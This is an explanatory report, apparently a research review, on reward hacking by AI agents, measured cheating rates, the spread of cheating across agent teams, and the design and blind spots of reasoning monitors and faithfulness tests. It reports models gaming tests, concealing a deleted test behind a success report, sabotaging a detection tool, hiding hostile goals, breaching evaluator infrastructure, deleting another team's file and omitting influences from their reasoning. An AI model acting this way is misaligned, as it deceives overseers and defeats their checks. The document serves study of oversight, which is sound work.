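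The model learned to hack, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, its results on a range of misalignment tests got sharply worse, although nobody had trained or told it to misbehave in those ways. When the researchers asked about its goals, in 50% of responses it described hostile aims in its private reasoning and then hid them behind a friendly answer. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of runs. Researchers call this spread from hacking to other misbehavior emergent misalignment. Ordinary safety training with human ratings only partly fixed it. The model then behaved well in chat-like conversations but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, so a developer who tested it mainly in conversation could have missed the problem.

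The researchers reduced this misalignment with a method they call inoculation prompting, which adds a line to the training prompt telling the model that reward hacking is acceptable in this setting. The model still hacked in more than 99% of cases, but its misalignment on the other tests fell by 75–90%. Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to associate cheating with bad character, so a model that cheats against instructions comes to behave badly in other ways too. If the prompt permits the hack, hacking no longer implies bad character.

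The experiment shows that the spread can happen, but not how often it happens in normal training, because the researchers supplied the hacks and chose the vulnerable tasks. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Anthropic found a similar pattern in another study in August 2026. Inoculation also leaves the hacking in place. Punishing hacks that a monitor finds in the reasoning is the obvious alternative, but OpenAI researchers showed in 2025 that this can teach a model to hide them.

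### How often current models cheat

Every model that UK AISI checked for cheating in its hacking tests tried to cheat. In these tests, a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters, while following rules about what it may attack. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. In one test that was impossible because of a setup error, the model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into UK AISI's own infrastructure, and set off a security alert.

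Other hacking tests have produced much higher figures. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, often by searching the internet for a published solution. An earlier audit found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from the same benchmark. Published capability scores may therefore be inflated when nobody has checked each run. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. That is a bigger effect than METR saw with o3, but cheating became more common in four of the models.

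The broadest recent comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company of that name launched in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that they don't end up in training data. These are some of the results for the 20 models tested:

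| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

InternetUA reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates, and that the rates for open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the highest. Rates for Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, about as wide a spread as across the industry.

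Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include both tampering with a scorer and crossing a boundary to get a job done. In one example from Faisal, an agent told to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is harmful, but it differs from faking a test result, so the tracker is better for ranking models than for predicting how often any of them will special-case a test.

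The rate of reward hacking also depends on the environment as much as on the model. Thaman ran the same 13 models in a standard setup and in a hardened one with stricter checks and no access to the scorer's files. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed about as many tasks. Fixing the environment is the most direct response to reward hacking because it narrows the gap between what is scored and what is intended, but it works only for loopholes that somebody has noticed.

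### How cheating spreads between agents

All these tests measure agents working alone, but companies increasingly run agents in teams that share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied such teams in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The tasks resembled the even-numbers example. One expected value in the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass. The instructions banned special-casing and told agents to write ABORT and explain if they couldn't finish the task as specified.

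Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could open a file that listed its teammates' code from the previous round, labeled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat also raised the cheating rate of GPT-4.1 from 9% to 86% and that of GPT-5.6 Terra from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

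Agents may copy an accepted cheat because they take its acceptance as permission, or because it shows them how to get past a test that had seemed impossible. Vaid found support for both explanations. When the file stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, which suggests that permission matters, but a large majority still copied the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat copied it. Rejecting a cheat therefore doesn't reliably prevent copying if other agents can still read it.

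Permission can lead agents to cheat even when they have no example to follow. In the first round of one experiment, when the shared file was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Single agents who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for agents with an empty file and no such sentence.

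Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbors. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the overall cheating rate to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when honest agents stayed silent. Warnings worked far better before the system had accepted a cheat than after. None of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem, but cheating did carry over within a single conversation. There, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% after seeing an empty file.

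These rates come from tasks where honest work always fails, so they are weak evidence of how common cheating is in ordinary teamwork. But they show that testing models one at a time can miss a large effect. Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory in the Hugging Face attack, where agents joined in partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

### Reasoning about the grader

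Those agents also spent days trying to find out how a scorer worked. OpenAI calls the reasoning behind this metagaming, which is when a model thinks about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, and not only about the situation in the prompt. Metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness, since a model can wonder about its grader during training or on a real job. The model can also be wrong, as the Hugging Face agents were when they feared a scorer that did not exist.

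Training a model on outcomes can encourage this habit, because working out what a grader prefers reliably raises scores on many different tasks. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the share of reasoning in which a monitor detected metagaming rose from 7.1% to 12.6% over the model's training.

Metagaming also makes it harder to measure whether a model is seeking reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares earlier and later versions of a model from the same line of training, using questions where graders and OpenAI prefer different things. One chain of thought from the later version includes the line "maybe this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI?" Judging by what the models wrote and did in such tests, reward-seeking stayed roughly flat over training and fell on some questions. The researchers then trained the models on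 synthetic documents that changed their beliefs about graders, so that the result no longer depended on what the models chose to write down. By this measure, reward-seeking increased with reinforcement learning. The researchers conclude that metagaming had probably distorted the first measurement.

This makes very low cheating rates hard to interpret. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test that gave models difficult hacking problems and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators of the attack, argued that Astra may care about the score as much as Sol did but expect the scorer to catch more kinds of cheating. Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment, replied that the improvement came from general techniques that predated the attack, and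 that nothing in Astra's training resembled this test. Chen also pointed to smaller improvements in realistic simulations of everyday use, which are harder for a model to recognize as tests.

Chen's second point is stronger. OpenAI's count of serious problems in simulated employee traffic fell by about half, whereas Astra's behavior in ordinary work should have improved little if it were only avoiding obvious traps. But that is much less than a fall from 56% to zero, and some of the difference may come from Astra recognizing the trap. The same doubt applies to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% on Gray Swan's tracker.

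### Whether reasoning training is the cause

Reasoning models arrived as models were also becoming more capable and taking on longer tasks. Either change could increase reward hacking without making models more inclined to cheat. A weak model may never find the loophole, and an agent that works for hours has more chances to cheat than one that answers a question.

The best way to separate these is to compare a model before and after reasoning training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) did this with four pairs of models in eight settings, five of which involved no coding. In one of those five, a customer service agent had to give every customer a link for rating its performance, and the test was whether it left out the link more often for angry customers. In all four pairs, the model with more reinforcement learning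 cheated more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in a pair where the first model had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models. On average, cheating rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others.

That pattern fits the mechanism, since developers train reasoning models heavily on code. The rise outside coding suggests that the tendency also generalizes. But part of the increase in the more complicated settings reflects greater capability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't make enough progress to cheat.

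Longer reasoning does not seem to be the main cause. In a separate test, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues let closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reason for longer. All of them cheated more often, but the effect was weak and varied with the setting. The two Claude models cheated as much or more with no reasoning at all, so a model can act on whatever training changed without a long chain of thought.

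Thaman made a similar comparison and also varied how hard the tasks were. The harder versions required more honest work, but the available shortcuts stayed the same:

| Model | Tasks completed | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
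| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

V3 and R1-Zero share the same pretraining and complete about as many tasks, so a difference in general capability can't easily explain why R1-Zero cheats 23 times as often. But the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero may cheat more partly because it never had the usual training to be a helpful assistant, which V3 had. The finished R1, which also had such training, cheated only 56% more often than V3 in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests.

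Difficulty also matters: all 13 models Thaman tested, including those that are not reasoning models, had higher exploit rates on harder tasks. The rate also rose with the number of steps in a task, but most of the rise came at the fifth step, the first where the agent could not check its own work against what the grader would look for. Length seems to matter mainly because long tasks contain more steps like that.

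More capable models do not always hack more. Claude Opus 4.5 completed the most tasks and never cheated on the standard ones. UK AISI found no clear trend with capability and attributes the differences between models largely to how developers train them. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a smaller comparison, found that Claude Opus 4 hacked less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hacking does seem to require some minimum ability. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that hacking in its coding tasks appeared only above a certain model size. Above that size, being better at predicting what the grader would accept did not always mean hacking more. Among the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models it compared, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 made the best predictions but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models.

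Overall, the evidence favors training as a cause. Outcome-based reinforcement learning makes models more inclined to exploit loopholes in scoring, especially on difficult tasks. But cheating can have other causes, since GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, copied its teammates' cheats in Vaid's experiments almost as readily as the newer Luna. Reasoning training also doesn't always lead to cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 had plenty of it and never cheated in those experiments.

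Outsiders still can't tell how much of the increase comes from hacks that training directly rewarded and how much from the general problem-solving style that training teaches. To find out, they would need access to leading models' training tasks, which developers rarely give. Anthropic has supplied one piece of direct evidence. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the company attributes Claude 3.7 Sonnet's special-casing of tests at least partly to reinforcement learning that rewarded this behavior.

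## How a monitor reads the reasoning and how much it catches

Agents produce far more text than people can check for cheating. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that nobody could realistically review 10,000 lines of complex code written by a programmer more skilled than the reviewer. Developers therefore rely on monitors, which are usually language models. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors as the main way developers now oversee the agents they run internally.

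### From transcript to flag

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by which parts of the transcript it sees, when it gives a judgment and how it scores suspicion. Some monitors judge every message as it arrives, some judge only the agent's own messages, and others read the whole transcript once the agent has finished.

The monitor also needs a precise question. "Did the agent misbehave?" is too vague, because an agent that fails and says so can look a lot like one that cheats. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes how the research organization Transluce wrote its questions. For each kind of misbehavior, Transluce gave a language model a rubric with a definition, a decision procedure and worked examples. The model judged whether the behavior was present, whether the case was a close call and whether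 it was severe. A case was severe if the misbehavior either was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code to production.

Other monitors give a score. Those that Pramod and colleagues tested rate suspicion from 1 to 10. Because a language model can rate the same run differently each time, the system averages several ratings and flags the run if the average passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more misbehavior but also flags more harmless runs, so the best setting depends partly on how many flags people have time to review. Researchers should fix the threshold before they see the test results, or they will overstate how well the monitor would do in use. *OwlSight* (2026), for example, chooses one threshold on separate validation data and keeps it for all 11 categories of reasoning that its monitor looks for.

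A flag usually leads to further checks before a person gets involved. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers in the company's internal system. The lowest is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that read the network's internal vectors. Above it are a model that reviews transcripts, an agent that investigates and a further automated investigation. People then decide how to respond. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that AI companies monitor their internal agents at least partly offline, so monitors and reviewers look at actions after the agents take them.

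The timing of a flag matters because some harm can't be undone. Pramod and colleagues describe a transcript in which an agent drafts an email meant to steal passwords at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and mails the stolen data to an attacker at message 68. A flag at message 71 would be correct but too late, and a flag at message 1 would stop an agent that had done nothing wrong. They gave a monitor credit only if its first flag came after the agent first committed to a harmful action and before the harm was complete. All the monitors they tested did poorly by this standard when a user had split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, even though some were good at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones.

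### What different monitors can see

One of Transluce's examples shows why it matters what the monitor can see. A coding agent that had to update a set of tests deleted one that kept failing. In its reasoning, it wrote that it had removed a failing test but that most of the core functionality was intact. It then told the user, with a green check mark, that it had converted the tests.

A reasoning-only monitor would read the admission but not the message to the user, so it couldn't tell that the agent had concealed the deletion. This kind of monitor is the best at finding motives and plans, including plans the agent hasn't acted on yet, but it can't check whether the agent's actions matched its reasoning. It also misses any influence on the agent that doesn't appear in the reasoning text.

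An action-only monitor sees the agent's tool calls, their results and the final answer. In this case it could compare the deleted test with the cheerful report, if it noticed the deletion among many edits. It would struggle more to tell a planted security hole from an accidental one. But action-only monitoring doesn't depend on the reasoning being available and honest, which is why *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it as the main setting. When monitors in that study could also read the reasoning, detection improved in cases where an agent revealed a hidden side task in its reasoning but left no sign of it in its tool calls.

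A full-context monitor sees all of this and can detect when the reasoning, the actions and the final report disagree. In principle it should never do worse than the other two, but the important line can be hard to find in a long transcript. Pramod and colleagues cite research by Arike and others in which monitors often did better when they saw less. One remedy is to have one model extract suspicious passages and another judge them.

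The question a monitor is asked can matter as much as what it is shown. Pramod and colleagues compared monitors that judge the agent's latest action with monitors that judge whether the content of the conversation points to a harmful goal. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful run above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. When someone had planted malicious instructions in a tool's output, the action-focused monitors reached 0.99 and the content-focused ones 0.52. The harmless runs contained the same instructions, but the agent had refused to follow them, so a monitor that looked only for malicious text had almost no way to tell harmful runs from harmless ones.

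### How OpenAI tests monitorability

In December 2025 OpenAI published *Monitoring Monitorability*, the broadest attempt so far to measure how much monitors can learn from a model's reasoning. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behavior. The property can be misbehavior or something innocent, such as whether the agent used a hint. The paper uses 13 evaluations of three types, across 24 environments.

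Intervention tests measure whether a monitor can tell when a change to the model's input affected its answer. For example, researchers might add a hint that points to answer B on a multiple-choice question, then run the question many times with and without the hint. If the model chooses B much more often with the hint, the hint must have influenced it, and the monitor should find evidence of that in the reasoning.

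Process tests use problems with only a few valid routes to the answer, such as math problems that require certain theorems. Human experts list the routes, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took.

Outcome-property tests rely on a fact about the result that researchers can check independently. For example, if a coding task is impossible to complete honestly, a model that passes the task's tests must have cheated. Researchers know this without reading the model's reasoning, but the monitor has to infer whether the model cheated from its reasoning or actions.

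Outcome-property tests come closest to what a developer needs from a monitor. The other types mainly measure whether a model mentions the influences on its answer and the steps it took, and a model could do that reliably in mathematics without being equally open about a plan to sabotage something. The labels in outcome-property tests can be wrong, though. A capable model might find an honest solution to a task that the designers believed was impossible, and the test would count that solution as cheating.

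OpenAI scores all three types with a metric called g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and the true negative rate is how often it clears cases that don't. A monitor that flags 90% of cheating runs and clears 80% of honest ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Because the rates are multiplied, a monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and so does one that flags nothing. Random guessing scores at most 0.25.

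Intervention tests adjust the monitor's true positive rate because the model would have given some of the hinted answers anyway. Suppose a model picks B in 20% of runs without the hint and 80% with it. Then the hint caused about 60 of every 80 B answers in the hinted runs, or 75%. Nobody can tell which answers those are, but the adjusted rate doesn't require the monitor to find the hint's influence in all 80.

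A g-mean² score depends on both the model under study and the monitor that reads its reasoning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) treats monitorability as a property of the model, but the score it reports holds only for the monitor it used. A low score may mean that the reasoning was uninformative or that the monitor failed to understand it. OpenAI had many monitors read the reasoning of one model, GPT-5 Thinking. Larger and more capable monitors generally did better, and so did monitors that reasoned for longer. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies used the same monitor.

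### What the tests found

OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. Besides its own models, it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model, whose full chains of thought outsiders could read. Monitorability was very low, however, on one evaluation, Scruples, which tests whether reasoning about pleasing the user is visible.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. With o4-mini as the monitored model, letting the monitor think for longer also helped more when it could read the chain of thought. This is encouraging for using a weaker, trusted model to oversee a stronger one. But the tests may favor monitors that read the reasoning. In an intervention test, the monitor has to work out why an answer changed, and a final answer of "B" rarely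 reveals the reason. The gap could be smaller for misbehavior that leaves traces in the record of actions, such as deleting a test.

Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, but shortening it doesn't always make monitoring harder. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to reason in fewer tokens. They tested whether a monitor could tell when a user's views or a misleading remark in a medical question had swayed the answer. Monitorability mostly didn't fall, since a model needs only a sentence to admit such an influence. It did fall in some cases when the reasoning was heavily compressed, and the size of the drop depended on how much shorter the reasoning was than the original model's, not on its absolute length.

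Larger models, by contrast, were generally harder to monitor. OpenAI gave the same reinforcement learning to a family of models whose pretraining compute ranged over two orders of magnitude, then compared their monitorability at equal levels of capability. A larger model can do more of its thinking within each forward pass, so it doesn't have to write as much down, and the results broadly fit this explanation. In general, a developer planning to run a large model with little reasoning could instead run a smaller one with more reasoning. The system would be easier to monitor and only slightly less capable, but the developer would have to pay for more computation, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one didn't fit the trend well, so the size of this tax is uncertain.

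OpenAI also measured monitorability during two large reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little, which eased the worry that outcome-based training might make reasoning less readable even when nobody grades the text. But two runs by one company are weak evidence about much larger runs or newer models.

Asking a model follow-up questions can sometimes give a monitor more evidence. OpenAI asked models questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" after they had answered, while their original reasoning was still in context. This improved monitorability, especially when the model had reasoned little the first time. Most of the benefit came from the new chain of thought, where the models disclosed more than in their replies. Monitors that saw only the replies gained less. A developer could ask such questions only on runs that already look suspicious,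 though OpenAI calls the results preliminary.

### Separating real effects from noise

In April 2026 OpenAI released most of the datasets and the code for the metric. It also added results on the full set of evaluations to the system cards for o3 and three versions of GPT-5. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the release and corrects a flaw in the original intervention tests.

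The flaw came from small samples. Each question is run 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without. Suppose a hint has no effect, but by chance the model picks the hinted answer 7 times with it and 5 times without. The original method kept every question with a positive difference, so it would have kept this one and treated 2 of the 7 answers as caused by the hint. The monitor would find no sign of the hint's influence, because there was none, and the score would count that as a miss. About half of the questions where the hint does nothing will show a positive difference by chance.

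The new method uses 18 runs from each group to test whether the effect is real, and it keeps the question only if the difference between the groups is more than 1.96 times its standard error. For example, if the model gives the hinted answer in 4 of 18 runs without the hint, it must give that answer in at least 10 of 18 runs with the hint for the question to be kept. The method then calculates g-mean² from the remaining 12 runs in each group. Using the same runs for both steps would reintroduce the problem, because questions would tend to pass when luck had exaggerated the effect. If fewer than 10% of the questions pass, OpenAI reports no score.

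The correction changed one of the more alarming results in the original paper. In a test for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task), monitorability had seemed to fall late in a training run, as if the model were learning to hide what it was doing. After the correction, too few questions passed from about step 600 onward to give a reliable score. Guan and colleagues read samples from before and after the drop and concluded that the later model mostly wasn't sandbagging, and that many of its wrong answers were ordinary mistakes.

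The episode shows that these tests become less informative as models behave better, because there are fewer examples of misbehavior for a monitor to detect. OpenAI's tests on harmless behavior still work then, but the company says it is an open question how well they predict failures in real use.

### When misbehavior is rare

Bad runs may make up half of a test set but are probably much rarer in ordinary use, where a flag is therefore more likely to be false. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor flags 90% of bad runs and 1% of harmless ones. In a million runs, it would flag 90 of the 100 bad ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Reviewers would get 10,089 flags, of which only about 1 in 112 is for a bad run.

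This monitor has a g-mean² of 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89, which looks excellent. The metric contains no term for how common misbehavior is, so it gives the same score at every rate. That is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't tell a developer how many false alarms to expect. The share of flags that are real, known as precision, does depend on the rate:

| Rate of bad runs | True flags per million runs | False flags per million runs | Share of flags that are real |
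|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 50 | 18,000 | 9,800 | 64.7% |

Real rates vary by the kind of misbehavior and by who is using the agent. In public coding sessions, Zhang found severe cases of agents weakening review of their work without permission in 1.9% of sessions, and severe overselling of results in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. The same monitor could therefore be practical in one setting and overwhelm its reviewers in another. Deliberate sabotage of safety research, the kind of act developers fear most, may be far rarer than either kind of misbehavior.

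Published tests seldom take this into account. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors of compromised or malfunctioning agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied that share. They also calculated how their own detectors would perform if attackers hijacked 2% of sessions. One detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

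The mix of harmless runs also affects how many alerts are real. When Abbasi and colleagues varied only the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks, the proportion of the same detector's alerts that were real ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. For reward hacking, the hard cases include honest failures, where an agent tries a task, fails and leaves behind something that looks like a botched hack. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) counts false alarms on honest failures and honest successes separately. Its main criterion for a successful monitor allowed the monitor to flag up to 20% of honest failures. That may be reasonable for a research benchmark, but a company running millions of agents couldn't review so many.

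False flags are a bigger problem in long runs if the monitor judges every step. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe meant to detect the moment when an agent gives in to pressure to leak information. The probe caught 31 of 38 leaking tool calls and flagged only 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the agent refused, but only 24% of the calls it flagged were leaks. At a nominal rate of one false flag in 20 calls, 59% of episodes contained at least one flag. That might be acceptable if a flag only sends one call to a reviewer, but if it halts the agent, more than half of the episodes would be interrupted.

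At five minutes per flag, a reviewer would need about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks, to check the 10,089 flags in the worked example and find the 90 bad runs among them. The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold. Suppose a stricter setting caught only 60% of bad runs but falsely flagged just 1 harmless run in 10,000. Reviewers would get about 160 flags, 60 of them real. The g-mean² would fall from 0.89 to 0.60, yet most developers would find the stricter monitor more useful. They would have trouble confirming its false-alarm rate, though, because even a test on 30,000 harmless runs with no false alarms would only just show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 10,000.

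Alternatively, a second model can check the flags before a person does, as in OpenAI's layered system. If the second model keeps 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, 81 true flags and about 500 false ones remain. This leaves far fewer flags for a person to review, but nine more cases are missed. The reduction will be smaller if the two models make the same mistakes, for instance if both flag honest failures as cheating.

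Human reviewers also miss sabotage. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors with AI assistance scored 21.9% at identifying 33 ways in which research had been sabotaged, with half credit for partial answers. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37.1% and GPT-6 Astra 32.6% on their own, although the study was too small to be sure that the models were better. Checking a flagged step should be easier than searching a whole transcript, but a reviewer who has just dismissed a hundred false alarms may well dismiss the next flag even if it is correct.

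Outsiders can't yet work out how much misbehavior AI companies' internal monitors miss. Anthropic and OpenAI test their monitors with synthetic attacks, transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might do. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many of them pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. How reassuring this is depends on how much misbehavior employees notice. If they notice only the obvious cases, the monitor could flag all of those and still miss everything subtle.

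## What the written reasoning leaves out

Even a perfect monitor can find only what a model has written down. The degree to which this written reasoning reflects what actually caused the answer is called faithfulness. Monitorability is a different property, because a monitor can sometimes catch misbehavior even when the reasoning is unfaithful.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) illustrates the difference with a model given a hard math problem and the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, later brings up 16 plus 7, and answers 23. Its reasoning is unfaithful because it gives a false account of where the numbers came from. But a reader can still see that the model didn't get 23 by solving the problem.

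A model might write out every step of a long analysis but leave out a slight preference that decided a close call. Nearly all of the text would be accurate, but a monitor looking for the preference would find nothing.

Many researchers treat the text as an explanation anyway. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did so.

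### Planting a cause and looking for it in the text

Researchers usually test faithfulness with a hint experiment, a simpler form of OpenAI's intervention tests. They record a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, say C, then ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)." If the model now picks A, the hint probably changed its answer. A judge, usually another language model, then checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint and relies on it. The faithfulness score is the share of switched answers whose chain of thought does both, often corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

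Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to the essay *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in some biasing feature. The feature affected the models' answers, but none of the chains of thought mentioned it. The models were prompted to reason rather than trained to, so the result left open whether models trained to reason would mention such features more often.

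Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* took up that question by testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), both models often failed to mention the hints they had used, with faithfulness rates as low as 25%. The rate depended heavily on the hint. METR notes that in Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model was faithful in 60% of cases when the hint was someone's opinion and in 0% when it was leaked grading code. The 0% figure is more troubling for safety because using leaked grading code is a form of reward hacking.

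A model that switches its answer hasn't necessarily used the hint, though. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 science questions with no hint. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. Anthropic's paper corrected for random guessing among all the options, but a model that has already ruled out two of the four will pick the right one more often than random guessing would. The test then counts the model as unfaithful for not mentioning a hint it never used.

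Redwood Research repeated the experiment on thirty models in 2026, using an automated system to run tests that people had designed. Anthropic had written in several system cards that the test was uninformative because its newer models rarely followed hints. Redwood found that every Claude model still followed them, though newer models did so less often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was barely swayed by a user's wrong opinion, but it followed wrong answers in leaked grading code far more often than any other kind of wrong hint.

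All thirty models were more faithful when the hint they followed was wrong. The median gap was 34 percentage points, and it was still 19 after the researchers dropped questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without help. The newest GPT-5.6 models had some of the highest rates of following wrong hints and rarely mentioned those hints. But OpenAI releases only summaries of those models' reasoning, so the full reasoning may mention the hints.

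Redwood also had two models judge the same R1 transcripts. Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, rated them much less faithful than Claude Opus 4.8, and its score was close to the one Anthropic had published. Nobody knows which score is right. Redwood also couldn't reproduce the rate at which R1 followed wrong hints. A single faithfulness percentage therefore means little without the questions, hints and judge behind it. In every version of the test, though, models sometimes used a hint without mentioning it.

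### What the reasoning mentions and the answer omits

Young measured how much people miss if they see only the answer. Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 questions, each with six kinds of misleading hint. The models followed the hint in 10,506 of about 35,000 responses. In those responses, Young searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

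Hint-related words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 55.4% of the cases, in both in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. So when a model's reasoning referred to the hint, its answer left the hint out 63% of the time. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B used hint-related words in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its 819 answers. Qwen3.5-27B had the lowest rate of using them in the reasoning but not in the answer, at 19.6% of cases.

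Where models mentioned a hint also depended on the type of hint. When models deferred to a professor, 58.8% of responses mentioned the professor in both the reasoning and the answer. When the hint was information the model wasn't supposed to have, 62.7% mentioned it only in the reasoning. Young suggests that this is a side effect of training that rewards only answers, rather than deliberate deception.

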